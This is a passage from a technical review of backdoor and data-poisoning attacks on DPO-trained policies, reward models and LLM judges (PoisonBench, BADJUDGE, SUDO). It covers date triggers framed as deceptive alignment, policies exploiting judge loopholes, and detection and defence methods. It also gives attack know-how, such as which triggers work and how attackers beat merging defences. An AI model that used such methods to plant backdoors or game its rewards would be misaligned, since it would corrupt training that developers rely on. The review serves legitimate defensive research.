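Llama-3-8b looks resistant to the standard trigger but almost defenceless against SUDO. The main results therefore reflect the use of one rather weak trigger as much as the models' general vulnerability. The seven strings that Rando and Tramèr tried in reward models worked about equally well, but that test measured only whether the ranking reversed. *PoisonBench* concludes that strings which don't fit the surrounding text tend to work better. A likely reason is that people end ordinary requests with "please" or "What do you think?", so clean comparisons with normal answers teach the policy to ignore those words.

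In the benchmark's fitted formulas, the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises linearly with the poisoning rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about four. The formulas describe only small effects, because the one for Trump in the same model gives a frequency above 100 percent at a poisoning rate of 3 percent.

### Other losses, and triggers the model never saw

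Several methods related to DPO use a different loss on the same comparisons. *PoisonBench* tested four of them on Llama-2-7b with the deterioration attack. IPO was the most resistant, losing 22.7 points on average against 30.0 for DPO, and the other three lost between 27.6 and 28.6. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed margin, so training stops widening the margin once a comparison reaches it, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But without the trigger, the poisoned IPO model's helpfulness still differed from a clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO, so the poison's effect was less specific to the trigger.

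rDPO, a method designed to handle wrong labels, barely helped (28.6). It corrects for labels that are wrong at random, but a backdoor attack makes labels wrong whenever a particular string appears.

Another experiment used dates. The poisoned comparisons had "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" in the prompt, and the clean ones had 2022 or 2023. The models then met years that had never occurred in training. These are the helpfulness scores:

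| Year in the prompt | Llama-3-8b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2021 | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2022–2023 (clean data) | 63.0–63.2 | 62.9–63.1 |
| 2024–2025 (poisoned data) | 27.2–27.5 | 17.9–18.8 |
| 2026 | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | 32.1 | 18.7 |

Both models behaved as though they had learned to treat any year after 2023 as the trigger. The results for 2020 and 2021 rule out the simpler explanation that they responded to any year except 2022 and 2023. Version numbers gave a similar pattern, though in Llama-3-8b the damage to helpfulness was smaller for numbers further from the poisoned ones. Deleting the string "Current year: 2024" from all prompts would leave most of this backdoor in place.

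The models in *PoisonBench* learned from their training data to behave worse after a certain date, and they generalized that rule. The paper presents this as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once in use, but the experiment gives no evidence that the models could tell whether they were in training.

### Ranking the attacker's way without writing it

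In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues trained two DPO models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on Anthropic's comparisons, with a tenth of the pairs poisoned. Both models learned the attacker's preference but seldom acted on it. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence, and the attacker wanted unsolicited negative remarks about it. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response contained such a remark and the rejected one gave similar information without it.

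| | Pythia, before | Pythia, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked the attacker's way (%) | 6.5 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 99.6 |
| Attack success on new prompts about AI (%) | 1 | 30 | 1 | 7 |

The ranking here uses the policy's raw probabilities, without a reference model. This makes the change more impressive, because training first had to overcome the policies' strong preference for the other response. Such reversals are usually hard. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), most models trained on preferences correctly rank fewer than 60 percent of the pairs in common data sets, and DPO has difficulty correcting even mild ranking errors in the reference model. The poisoned pairs may have been easier to learn because they all train the same preference on the same topic.

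Wu and colleagues point to DPO's loss to explain why the policies so seldom wrote the responses they had learned to rank first. The loss rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses, even if the preferred one becomes less likely. Suppose the attacker's response starts with a log-probability of −80 and the alternative with −70. If training moves them to −82 and −95, the attacker's response now ranks first by a wide margin, but the policy is about seven times less likely to write it than before. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair.

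Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the attacker's response. When *PoisonBench* moved its content injection attack to the supervised fine-tuning stage, the average success rate rose from 3.6 to 86.4 percent in Phi-2 and from 42.5 to 95.3 percent in Llama-3-8b.

Part of the gap may reflect the policies' failure to generalize, since the rankings come from training pairs and the attack success from new prompts. Ranking held-out pairs would show how much of the gap this explains, but the appendix doesn't include those rankings. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open the related question of how well DPO policies generalize to unfamiliar prompts compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

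*PoisonBench* shows that DPO does not always protect the policy's behaviour, with an 82-point average for Qwen-1.5-14b. It also found increases of under 4 points each for Tesla and Trump in Qwen-2.5-7b, so 7 percent is not unusual for a model of that family.

### Using the implicit reward to examine a suspect model

The formula for the implicit reward applies to any model fine-tuned from a known starting point, including one trained with PPO. In 2024, *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, by Xie, Gao and colleagues, used the formula to examine the five backdoored competition models, with the unmodified Llama-2 7B as the reference.

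For each prompt, the test takes a harmless response and a harmful one and computes the difference in implicit reward, which the paper calls ReGap. A negative value means that the model prefers the harmful response. (Since β only scales the result, an auditor doesn't need to know it.) Xie and colleagues then counted how often ReGap was negative under three conditions:

| Suffix on the prompt | Prompts on which the model prefers the harmful response |
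|---|---|
| None | about 20% |
| Triggers planted in the other four models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | nearly 99% |

The separation is wide, but a single negative value is weak evidence of a planted trigger, because a fifth of plain prompts also produce one. An auditor would have to measure the rate of negative values over many prompts. Even a large increase in that rate doesn't prove that a string was planted, since unrelated triggers doubled it on average and, in one model, some of them raised it above 50 percent.

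Xie and colleagues also generated each harmful response by running the suspect model with its true trigger, which an auditor would not have. A model naturally assigns high probability to text it has just produced from the same prompt, so a figure near 99 percent is much less surprising. The experiment confirms a known trigger, but finding an unknown one would require harmful responses from another source and a search over possible strings.

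The paper includes such a search, ReMiss, but Xie and colleagues used it to find ordinary jailbreaks in chat models without planted backdoors. On Vicuna-13B, ReGap separated successful from failed jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.82 for the usual measure, the probability of a target response. No one has yet tested whether the search would recover a planted string.

An auditor needs a reference model to tell whether training made a response likely or whether it is common text anyway. When Xie and colleagues removed the reference from their search against Llama-2-7b-chat, its success rate with ten attempts per prompt fell from 10.6 percent to zero. The reference evidently doesn't have to be the exact model that the suspect model was trained from, since a much smaller model, TinyLlama-1.1B, restored the 10.6 percent rate, although success on the first attempt stayed at zero, compared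 with 4.8 percent with the original reference.

The reference model does need to be free of the same backdoor. In the earlier two-response example, suppose the attacker had already poisoned the reference model, so that it too gives the harmful answer 30 percent of the time after the trigger. The policy's probabilities then match the reference's, and both implicit rewards are zero, so the measurement doesn't reveal the backdoor even though the policy behaves as before. This could easily happen with models like the SUDO policies, whose fine-tuning data was poisoned as well. An auditor who used the fine-tuned checkpoint as the reference would see only what reinforcement learning had added. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using the base model, from before both stages, as the reference.

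## Language models used as judges: a trigger that raises the grade

Many developers now score responses with a language model that writes its verdict in words. This judge either grades one response, say from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. Developers first used judges to compare finished models, and now also use them to supply rewards in training. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, describes training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. Some judges are general chatbots prompted to grade. Others are trained on thousands of graded examples, and anyone who can tamper with those examples can plant a backdoor.

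### An attacker who wants a better grade

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who enters a model in a contest decided by a judge. The attacker trains the model to put a trigger in every answer and poisons the judge's training data so that the trigger earns the top grade. The trigger is in the text being judged, not in the user's prompt.

Their main judge was Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 100,000 examples to write feedback followed by a grade from 1 to 5. They tried three triggers: the rare word "cf", a biblical style and an unusual sentence structure. In each case they poisoned 10 percent of the examples, with three levels of access:

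- With minimal access, the attacker plants text on websites and hopes that a developer collects it. The attacker can't set the grades, so the trigger went only into responses that already had a 5.
- With partial access, the attacker is a dishonest annotator who also sets the grades but can't choose which examples the developer uses. The trigger went into random responses, all regraded as 5.
- With full access, the attacker also chooses the examples, and regraded only responses that had scored below 5. An attacker who uploads a finished judge for others to download has this much control.

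The table shows the grades for the attacker's answers to 80 questions.

| Access | Trigger | Mean grade, clean judge | Mean grade, poisoned judge | Graded 5 by poisoned judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Word | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.3 |
| Minimal | Style | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Minimal | Structure | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Partial | Word | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25.0 |
| Partial | Style | 2.38 | 4.62 | 85.0 |
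| Partial | Structure | 1.38 | 1.70 | 10.0 |
| Full | Word | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8 |
| Full | Style | 1.77 | 4.00 | 62.5 |
| Full | Structure | 1.77 | 4.71 | 87.5 |

The answers were poor; GPT-4o-mini, grading them independently, gave them averages of 1.6 to 1.7. With full access and the trigger "cf", the attack worked about as well on two other judges, with mean grades of 4.81 from Qwen1.5-7B and 4.69 from Llama-3-8B.

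The abstract reports that the weakest attacker inflated the grade by 20 percent. This figure seems to be the rise from 1.31 to 2.33 as a share of the maximum grade of 5. Relative to the original grade, the rise is 78 percent. It occurred only with the trigger "cf", and only one of the 80 answers got a 5. The other two triggers slightly lowered the grade.

### How much does 1 percent poisoning achieve?

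In the paper's most striking result, poisoning 1 percent of the data, about 1,000 examples, tripled the attacker's grade from 1.4 to 4.6, according to the main text. The appendix gives a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, a little more than double. Both figures are for an attacker with full access, who can upload a finished judge and so has little need to keep the number of poisoned examples small.

The attack was also easier to detect than the main text suggests. Tong and colleagues measured clean accuracy as the share of ordinary answers on which the judge gave exactly the same grade as GPT-4o-mini. They describe a drop of about 5 points at 1 percent poisoning, but the appendix shows this accuracy halving, from 45 to 22.5 percent. By contrast, the poisoned reward models in the SUDO experiment lost almost no clean accuracy. A developer who compared this judge's grades on ordinary answers with another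 model's would probably notice a problem.

The comparison between levels of access is also unreliable. The original grades were evenly spread from 1 to 5, so the annotator with partial access must have raised about 8,000 grades. Only 25 percent of answers received a 5 after that attack, compared with at least 76 percent when an annotator with full access raised 1,000 grades. Variation between training runs might explain this gap, which is probably too large to come from the choice of examples. The paper describes its main results as averages over three random seeds, but every percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 80 answers, as it would with a single run.

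Judges that pick a winner were harder to attack. With full access, the "cf" trigger raised the attacker's win rate against Gemma-9b-it from 22.5 to 95 percent, but the style and structure triggers lowered it at every level of access. The successful attack also cut the judge's clean accuracy from 79 to 54 percent, close to chance.

Tong and colleagues also poisoned 10 percent of the training data for two other kinds of judge. One was a small safety filter that detects toxic prompts. According to the results, it let toxic prompts through 82.9 percent of the time, up from 45 percent before poisoning, but the abstract gives the higher figure as 89 percent. The other was a model that ranks documents for a search system. It put the poisoned document first for 96.9 percent of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7 percent without poisoning. The ranking result is more impressive because the rate without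 poisoning was so low.

### A trigger in the prompt and a trigger in the response

A judge that writes grades is trained on absolute targets, such as a grade of 5, so an attacker can directly train it to raise the grades of all responses to a prompt. The human comparisons used to train the usual reward model don't determine such a shift, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. When Tong and colleagues moved the trigger "cf" from the response to the instruction, the judge's mean grade still rose from 1.46 to 3.81. With "cf" in the rubric, it rose from 1.48 to 4.44.

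The two positions would have very different effects on a policy trained with GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose the judge grades four responses, A to D:

| Trigger | Grades of A, B, C, D | Rewards after GRPO's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| In the prompt | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In response D | 3, 2, 2, 5 | 0, −0.82, −0.82, 1.63 |

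If a trigger in the prompt raises every response's grade to 5, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the trigger is in response D instead, the worst response gets the highest reward.

A trigger in the response also works without a user typing it. SUDO had to be in the training prompts, and someone later had to type it. The policy writes its own responses, so if it happens to produce the trigger and gets a high grade, training makes the trigger more likely on all kinds of prompts. A response with the trigger then no longer has to be good to get a high grade, so the attack could spoil a whole training run.

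### Would a policy find the trigger?

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned the contestant to write the trigger and trained no policy on the judge's grades. The claim that a policy would learn to write a trigger planted in a judge through poisoned data is therefore an inference, though several related experiments support it.

The closest study used a judge with a planted preference but no poisoned data. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge's scores. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 to responses with a chosen feature, such as certain words. The policy began to exploit the bonus for words after 116 steps on instruction-following tasks and after 91 on health questions. On the instruction tasks, the monitoring tools reported answers stuffed with the word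 "empower". The policy trained on those tasks scored 27.3 percent on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 percent for a policy trained without the bonus and 31.7 percent before training.

Two of the eight planted preferences had no such effect. The policy never learned to use blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks or a particular layout in health answers, probably because it rarely produced them to begin with. Among the other six, it tended to learn a feature sooner if good answers already contained it more often than bad ones.

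An unpoisoned judge can have the same effect by accident. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a policy collapsed into writing openers such as "Thought process:" because the judge accepted them as correct answers. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out which of these strings a policy will exploit first. They multiplied the number of responses per training step (256) by the share containing the string and the rate at which the judge accepts it:

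rewarded responses per step = 256 × P(policy writes the string) × P(judge accepts it).

In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a string, the first string it exploited had the highest value by this measure. No string with a value below 1.92 rose sharply in use within the 300 training steps.

By this standard, "cf" is a poor trigger for corrupting a policy. If a poisoned judge accepts it 94 percent of the time, the policy would have to write it in about 0.8 percent of its responses to reach the threshold of 1.92. A policy that wrote it once in 100,000 responses would earn a reward for it about once every 400 steps. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a single small policy solving maths problems, but a word that rare falls short of it by a factor of hundreds.

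An attacker could get around this by choosing a trigger that the policy already writes, or by poisoning its fine-tuning data too. Lyu and colleagues put two exploitable strings into a total of 3 to 3.8 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and the policy began using one of them in all six runs. This fits Baumgärtner and colleagues' finding that their attack depended on how often the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the name.

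A developer may be able to catch this during training. In the experiments with planted bonuses, an AI agent that compared early and late responses detected the change in all six affected runs, without knowing what the bonus rewarded. Monitors that examined a few training steps separately missed three of the six.

### Averaging the weights of several judges

The most effective defence in *BADJUDGE* was to average the weights of two judges that started from the same model. One graded single responses and the other picked the better response. Some developers already merge such judges to get a model that can do both, so the defence adds almost no work.

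The table compares it with two alternatives when the trigger is "cf" and the attacker has full access. One is fine-tuning, which is further training on clean examples. The other is adding worked examples to the judge's prompt, which are five sample judgements with reasons.

| Judge | Mean grade | Graded 5 (%) | Attacker's wins in pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.51 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Poisoned, no defence | 4.90 | 93.8 | 95.0 |
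| Poisoned, worked examples | 4.65 | 75.0 | 93.8 |
| Poisoned, fine-tuning | 2.79 | 6.3 | not reported |
| Poisoned, averaged weights | 1.62 | 0 | 58.8 |

The abstract's claim that averaging cuts the attack success rate to nearly zero holds for single grades. In pairwise comparisons, however, the attacker still won 59 percent of the time, more than twice as often as with a clean judge. Training a policy on those verdicts would still reward it for writing the trigger.

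The idea comes from Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, who tested it on models that classify text. Their explanation is that a backdoor in one model becomes a minority once other models join the average. Fine-tuning adds some change Δ to the starting weights W₀, so the average of n models is

W = W₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n.

Averaging the Δs of n models reduces a component b that produces the backdoor to b/n if only one model has it, but leaves b unchanged if every model has the same b.

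Their results on film reviews are consistent with this. A rare-word trigger worked every time in the poisoned model. It worked 59 percent of the time after that model was averaged with one clean model, and 13 percent after four more models with different backdoors were added. A clean model alone gave the attacker's answer on 9 percent of those reviews. The relative length of training also mattered. In one test, a backdoored model trained for nine epochs and averaged with a clean one trained for three kept a success rate of 67 percent.

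Averaging would therefore probably fail if all the judges had learned the same backdoor from the same poisoned data. It worked in *BADJUDGE* even though both judges were poisoned, apparently with the same trigger. But one had learned to write a 5 and the other to name a winner, so the changes to their weights may have had little in common. Averaging several judges trained on one poisoned data set would be a much harder test. An attacker can also prepare for the defence, as *BadMerging* (2024) demonstrates with backdoors designed to survive merging.

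### Detectors that failed

Tong and colleagues rule out rewriting answers before they are graded, because style is supposed to count toward the grade. Instead, they tried three ways of detecting the trigger. One looks for words that make a text less predictable to a small language model. It flagged 94 percent of answers with "cf", but also 83 percent of answers without a trigger. Another looks for words that cause abrupt changes in the judge's internal activations. It missed every answer with "cf" or the biblical style.

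The third detector is worth trying again. It relies on the poisoned training examples having kept their original feedback, including any criticism, with only the grade changed. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, checked whether the judge's feedback contradicted its grade, and flagged only 26 percent of the judgements on answers with "cf", compared with 78 percent of those on clean answers.

However, the prompt printed in the appendix tells the model to answer "yes" if the feedback and grade conflict, but its five worked examples use "yes" for matching pairs and "no" for conflicting ones. If the model followed the examples, its answers mean the opposite of what the paper assumes. The detector would then have caught 74 percent of the "cf" cases, with false alarms on 23 percent of clean answers.

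## Strings that move reward models nobody has poisoned

Reward models trained on ordinary data change their rankings when someone adds a phrase to a response, rewords it or suggests an answer in the prompt, so a string that reverses a ranking isn't necessarily a planted trigger. The string SUDO had no effect on an unpoisoned model, but that test covered only one string and one family of models. Before calling a string a backdoor, an auditor needs to know how much other text changes the scores of unpoisoned reward models.

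Several studies from 2026 measured how strings change the rewards given by models that, as far as anyone knows, contain no backdoor. Four of the studies tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ("Skywork-Llama-8B" below), which ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The reward changes they measured on this model are on the same scale.

### Warnings on good answers, endorsements on bad ones

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests the poisoned SUDO model and three clean ones. In one test, the researchers added a warning to the response people preferred, such as "This content is potentially unsafe and violates recommended guidelines", and an endorsement to the rejected one, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users". In another, they identified the words in both responses that most affected the score and had GPT-4o reword them without changing the meaning, for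 up to 15 rounds.

The table gives the results in percent for Anthropic's harmlessness pairs and for the factual questions in TruthfulQA. The flip rates count only pairs that the model ranked correctly at first.

| Reward model | Harmlessness: correct at first | Flipped by phrases | Flipped by rewording | TruthfulQA: correct at first | Flipped by phrases | Flipped by rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
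| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 28.4 | 85.0 | 63.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-4B | 63.8 | 33.1 | 37.8 | 28.4 | 71.9 | 64.1 |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0 | 76.0 | 53.2 | 14.4 | 99.4 | 60.0 |
| Poisoned SUDO model | 73.9 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 63.6 | 23.9 | 27.7 |

The phrase figures overstate the effect of any one phrase, because a ranking counts as flipped if any of five pairs of phrases flips it. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the average flip rate for a single pair is between about 7 percent, if no two pairs flipped the same ranking, and 36 percent, if all five flipped the same ones. The rewording figures come from a search against each pair of responses, so they measure how often a damaging rewording exists. An ordinary rewording would have a much smaller effect.

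Flip rates were also higher where the model had originally ranked fewer pairs correctly, with only small exceptions across the four models and two data sets. On TruthfulQA, the three clean models scored the wrong answer higher in at least 70 percent of pairs, so they can't have been judging mainly by truth. In the few pairs they ranked correctly, the two scores were probably close, so a small change could reverse the order. Beaver-7B's 76 percent flip rate on the harmlessness pairs needs similar caution, because its original rankings were barely better than chance.

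The poisoned model was more robust to phrases and rewording than any of the clean ones, probably because its training comparisons came from the same source as the harmlessness pairs, though it also did best on TruthfulQA. Either way, the comparison strengthens the earlier evidence that poisoning had not made the model fragile in general.

Like the stock phrases that Shen and colleagues planted in responses, these strings can flip a ranking more simply than SUDO does. The earlier pair of responses had a margin of 1.6. If a warning lowers any reward by 1 and an endorsement raises any reward by 1, adding the warning to the higher-scoring response and the endorsement to the other changes the margin to −0.4, which flips the ranking.

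### Would a person change their mind too?

A flip in a reward model's ranking is a mistake only if the human ranking stays the same. The definition in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* covers only changes that leave the human preference intact, but the paper reports no test in which people ranked the altered responses. Some of the phrases may change the human ranking too.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The correct answer, August 2, 1776, comes with a warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the wrong answer, July 4, comes with an endorsement. Someone who knows the date would still choose the correct answer, though they might think less of an assistant that gives the right date and then casts doubt on it, but others might reasonably heed the warning. Many of Anthropic's harmlessness pairs contain two responses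 of similar quality, and in those pairs a false warning could change even a careful annotator's choice.

The endorsement deserves much less weight, because any response can call itself safe. But it matters more for training than the warning does, because a policy can learn to praise its own answers but can't attach warnings to the answers it competes with. The researchers always added the two together, so their figures don't show how many rankings the endorsement alone would have flipped.

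Rewording raises a milder version of the same doubt. In another example, the preferred response begins by saying that the user seems to drink to calm down under stress. The reworded version begins "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to for unwinding". The advice that follows is much the same, but the tone is flippant, and some annotators would rate the response lower for it.

Questions with known answers avoid most of this difficulty. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, on such questions. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, while leaving the wrong answer unhedged, lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. A person who knew the answer would have no reason to switch to the wrong one.

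### Text in the prompt

Those additions all went into the responses. SUDO goes into the prompt, so the closest comparison is with other text that both responses share.

Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without any suggestion, then added a user's suggestion of either a wrong answer or the correct one to the prompt. The second column below gives the share of cases in which the model favoured the wrong answer the user suggested. The third, calculated from their results, gives the share in which it failed to favour the correct answer even when the user suggested it.

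| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion (%) | Fails to favour a correct suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 39.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 16.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 10.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 4.1 |

Text in the prompt can therefore flip many of a clean model's rankings, with a single attempt and no search. A correct suggestion should not push a model away from the right answer, so the failures in the last column presumably come from the mere presence of extra text. AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost none of these failures, so nearly all of its 58 percent comes from following the user's suggestion. DeBERTa, the oldest and weakest of the five, lost 40 percent of its correct rankings even when the user was right, so much of its 63 percent may come from the extra text alone.

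No single suffix could produce this effect on every question, because the user has to name a particular wrong answer each time. SUDO contains no information about which response the model should favour.

Rewording a prompt without changing what it asks has much less effect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model reword each of 469 prompts in three ways, then scored the same responses under every version with seven reward models. A second language model judged that 90 percent of the rewordings kept the task the same. Rewording accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of the variance in scores, a typical shift of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas pairing a response with an unrelated prompt lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations.

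Part of even this small change must be a shift common to both responses, which can't affect their ranking. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's published variances allow a rough estimate of how much the rest could affect rankings. If the two responses' shifts were independent and scores followed a normal distribution, the ranking would differ between two wordings of the same prompt for about 7 to 14 percent of response pairs, mostly pairs with close scores. The true share is probably lower, since the shifts are unlikely to be fully independent.

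For the two clean Skywork models, rewording the responses flipped about 40 percent of the correctly ranked harmlessness pairs. Those rewordings came from a search, while Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took whatever their language model wrote. The two studies also used different data and reworded text in different places, so the gap can't all be due to the search. But an auditor who wants to know whether a string is unusual should compare it with text that nobody chose for its effect.

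### Triple spaces and invented details

Many odd preferences in reward models do not come from an attack. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used language models to search for such preferences in Skywork-Llama-8B. One model examined responses and their rewards and proposed features that high-scoring responses seemed to share. Other models rewrote responses to add each feature, changing as little else as possible, and the average change in reward measured the feature's effect. The search kept features that raised the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for a human judge, disliked. It then generated and tested variations on them.

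After several rounds on 20 topics, the search produced 17 candidates, 10 of which passed a final test on new prompts. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words, which the search found by accident. One sampled response contained a typo, so the first proposal was spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40. Repeated words, a variation on that proposal, lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces, tried next, raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. The effect appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

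The table lists some of the changes. All are averages for Skywork-Llama-8B, but the prompts differ, and the figure for triple spaces comes from a small batch used during the search.

| Feature added to the response | Prompts | Average change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +0.41 |
| Bold text | How-to guides | +1.04 |
| A list | How-to guides | +2.30 |
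| A list | Broad mixture | +0.02 |
| Emojis | Broad mixture | −2.20 |
| Invented details | Events that never happened | +2.52 |

The preference for invented details is more worrying than the one for spaces. In the search, the reward model favoured made-up quotations from officials when users asked about fictitious events. Wang and colleagues then tested plausible false details more broadly. Including them raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but Claude preferred the responses that had them only 16 percent of the time.

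The two lines for lists matter for any test of a suspected trigger. Lists barely change the reward model's scores in general but raise them sharply in how-to guides. An auditor who tests a string on only one kind of prompt could judge it powerful or harmless, depending on the kind.

These are average changes in reward, not flip rates. An average increase of 0.41 can reverse only pairs whose rewards were already close, unless the effect varies widely between responses.

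Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained policy may not learn features it rarely produces, such as triple spaces, which appeared in none of their sampled responses. Another of the ten features was praising users' vigilance as responsible skepticism when they wanted support for a conspiracy theory. The reward model favoured responses that did this, and training could easily make them more common, since a third of the sampled responses already did it.

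Wang and colleagues tested only models from the Skywork-V2 family. They also used Claude's judgement instead of human judgement, though few people would want three spaces between words or false details about an event that never took place.

### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

A more powerful search can find far larger errors than the modest preferences described so far. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimised meaningless text to score highly on a chosen reward model. They ran two versions of the search against each of two models and compared the results with answers from GPT-5 on 100 prompts. The table gives mean rewards.

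| Response | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Optimised nonsense, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised nonsense, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |

On Skywork-Llama-8B, all 800 responses from the second version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, by an average of 26 points, about ten times the gain from invented details. Most people would see at a glance that these responses are worthless, since they consist of repeated fragments of code, punctuation and words from several languages.

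The random tokens, which serve as a control, scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model does not simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. Before training, even the second version of the search produced text that averaged −18. High-scoring nonsense must be rare, but the search could find it by using the reward model's scores as feedback.

These are whole responses of up to 2,048 tokens, not suffixes, and at least some of them could not be shortened to suffix length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the first version's responses to Skywork-Llama-8B at various lengths, the average score was about 7 points at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and rose above 30 only with the full text. Unlike SUDO, which makes the model reverse its preference between two ordinary responses, the nonsense only raises its own score.

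The result still matters for backdoor detection, because a search that looks only for strings with extreme scores can find them in a model that nobody has tampered with. The competition with five backdoored chat models raised a similar problem.

### What sets a planted trigger apart

A string's position does not reliably show whether a reward model has been poisoned. Most of the additions described above go into a response, but a user's wrong suggestion is in the prompt, like SUDO, and it still shifts clean models' scores. SUDO is unusual because it reverses rankings from the prompt without any hint about which response to favour. A meaningless suffix may well change a clean model's scores, but there is no obvious reason for it to move the scores of the better and worse responses in opposite directions.

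A string that works only after a long search is much weaker evidence of a backdoor than SUDO, which needed only one attempt at each pair. An auditor who finds a string by searching should run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on a clean model and compare the results.

A high flip rate doesn't prove poisoning either. On TruthfulQA, added phrases flipped 99.4 percent of the rankings that Beaver-7B had got right, more than SUDO flipped in the poisoned model on any data set. SUDO's 92.5 percent on the harmlessness pairs stands out because the poisoned model had resisted phrases and rewording best on those same pairs. The useful comparison is therefore between different strings on one model and one set of pairs.

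Testing the string on other reward models takes little effort and often helps show whether it is a planted trigger. A planted trigger should work only in models trained on the poisoned data, whereas warnings and endorsements flipped rankings in all four models tested. If a string flips rankings in several unrelated models, it probably exploits a weakness they share.

A string that works on only one reward model is harder to interpret, because it may be a backdoor or merely exploit a quirk of that model, and clean models have quirks too. In Fein and colleagues' tests on school mathematics, DeBERTa favoured long-winded correct answers, while several newer models penalised them and more often chose a shorter wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues optimised their nonsense text separately for each reward model and did not report whether text made for one also worked on the other.

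The direction of the flips could help to settle such cases. The effect of the endorsement and the warning depends on where they are, so moving the endorsement to the better response and the warning to the worse one should improve the model's accuracy. SUDO, by contrast, corrects many of the model's mistakes but also makes its correct rankings wrong. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did not test swapping the phrases. The closest comparison with SUDO would be to add a range of meaningless suffixes to the prompt and count how many rankings flip in several clean reward models, but none of these studies did this.

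## Looking inside a poisoned reward model: detection and repair

Every test of the published SUDO reward model so far has looked only at its scores. Someone who has the model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The second half of *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses these activations to detect altered pairs and repair the rankings without retraining the model. The better of its two repairs restored 95 percent of the rankings SUDO had flipped. But the researchers built the detector and both repairs from examples that contained SUDO, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have such examples.

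### Rewriting activations as features

For each token, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters passes 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. A single number rarely means much, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a much longer list, which here had 16,384 features.

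An encoder turns the activations h into feature activations z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild the original vector:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W₂, and ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus a constant. Training minimizes

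‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₆₃₈₄).

The first part penalizes inaccurate rebuilding and the rest penalizes active features, so most features stay at zero for any given token. Researchers don't specify what the features should mean, but find out afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one. The rebuilt vector is never perfect, so replacing h with ĥ always loses some information.

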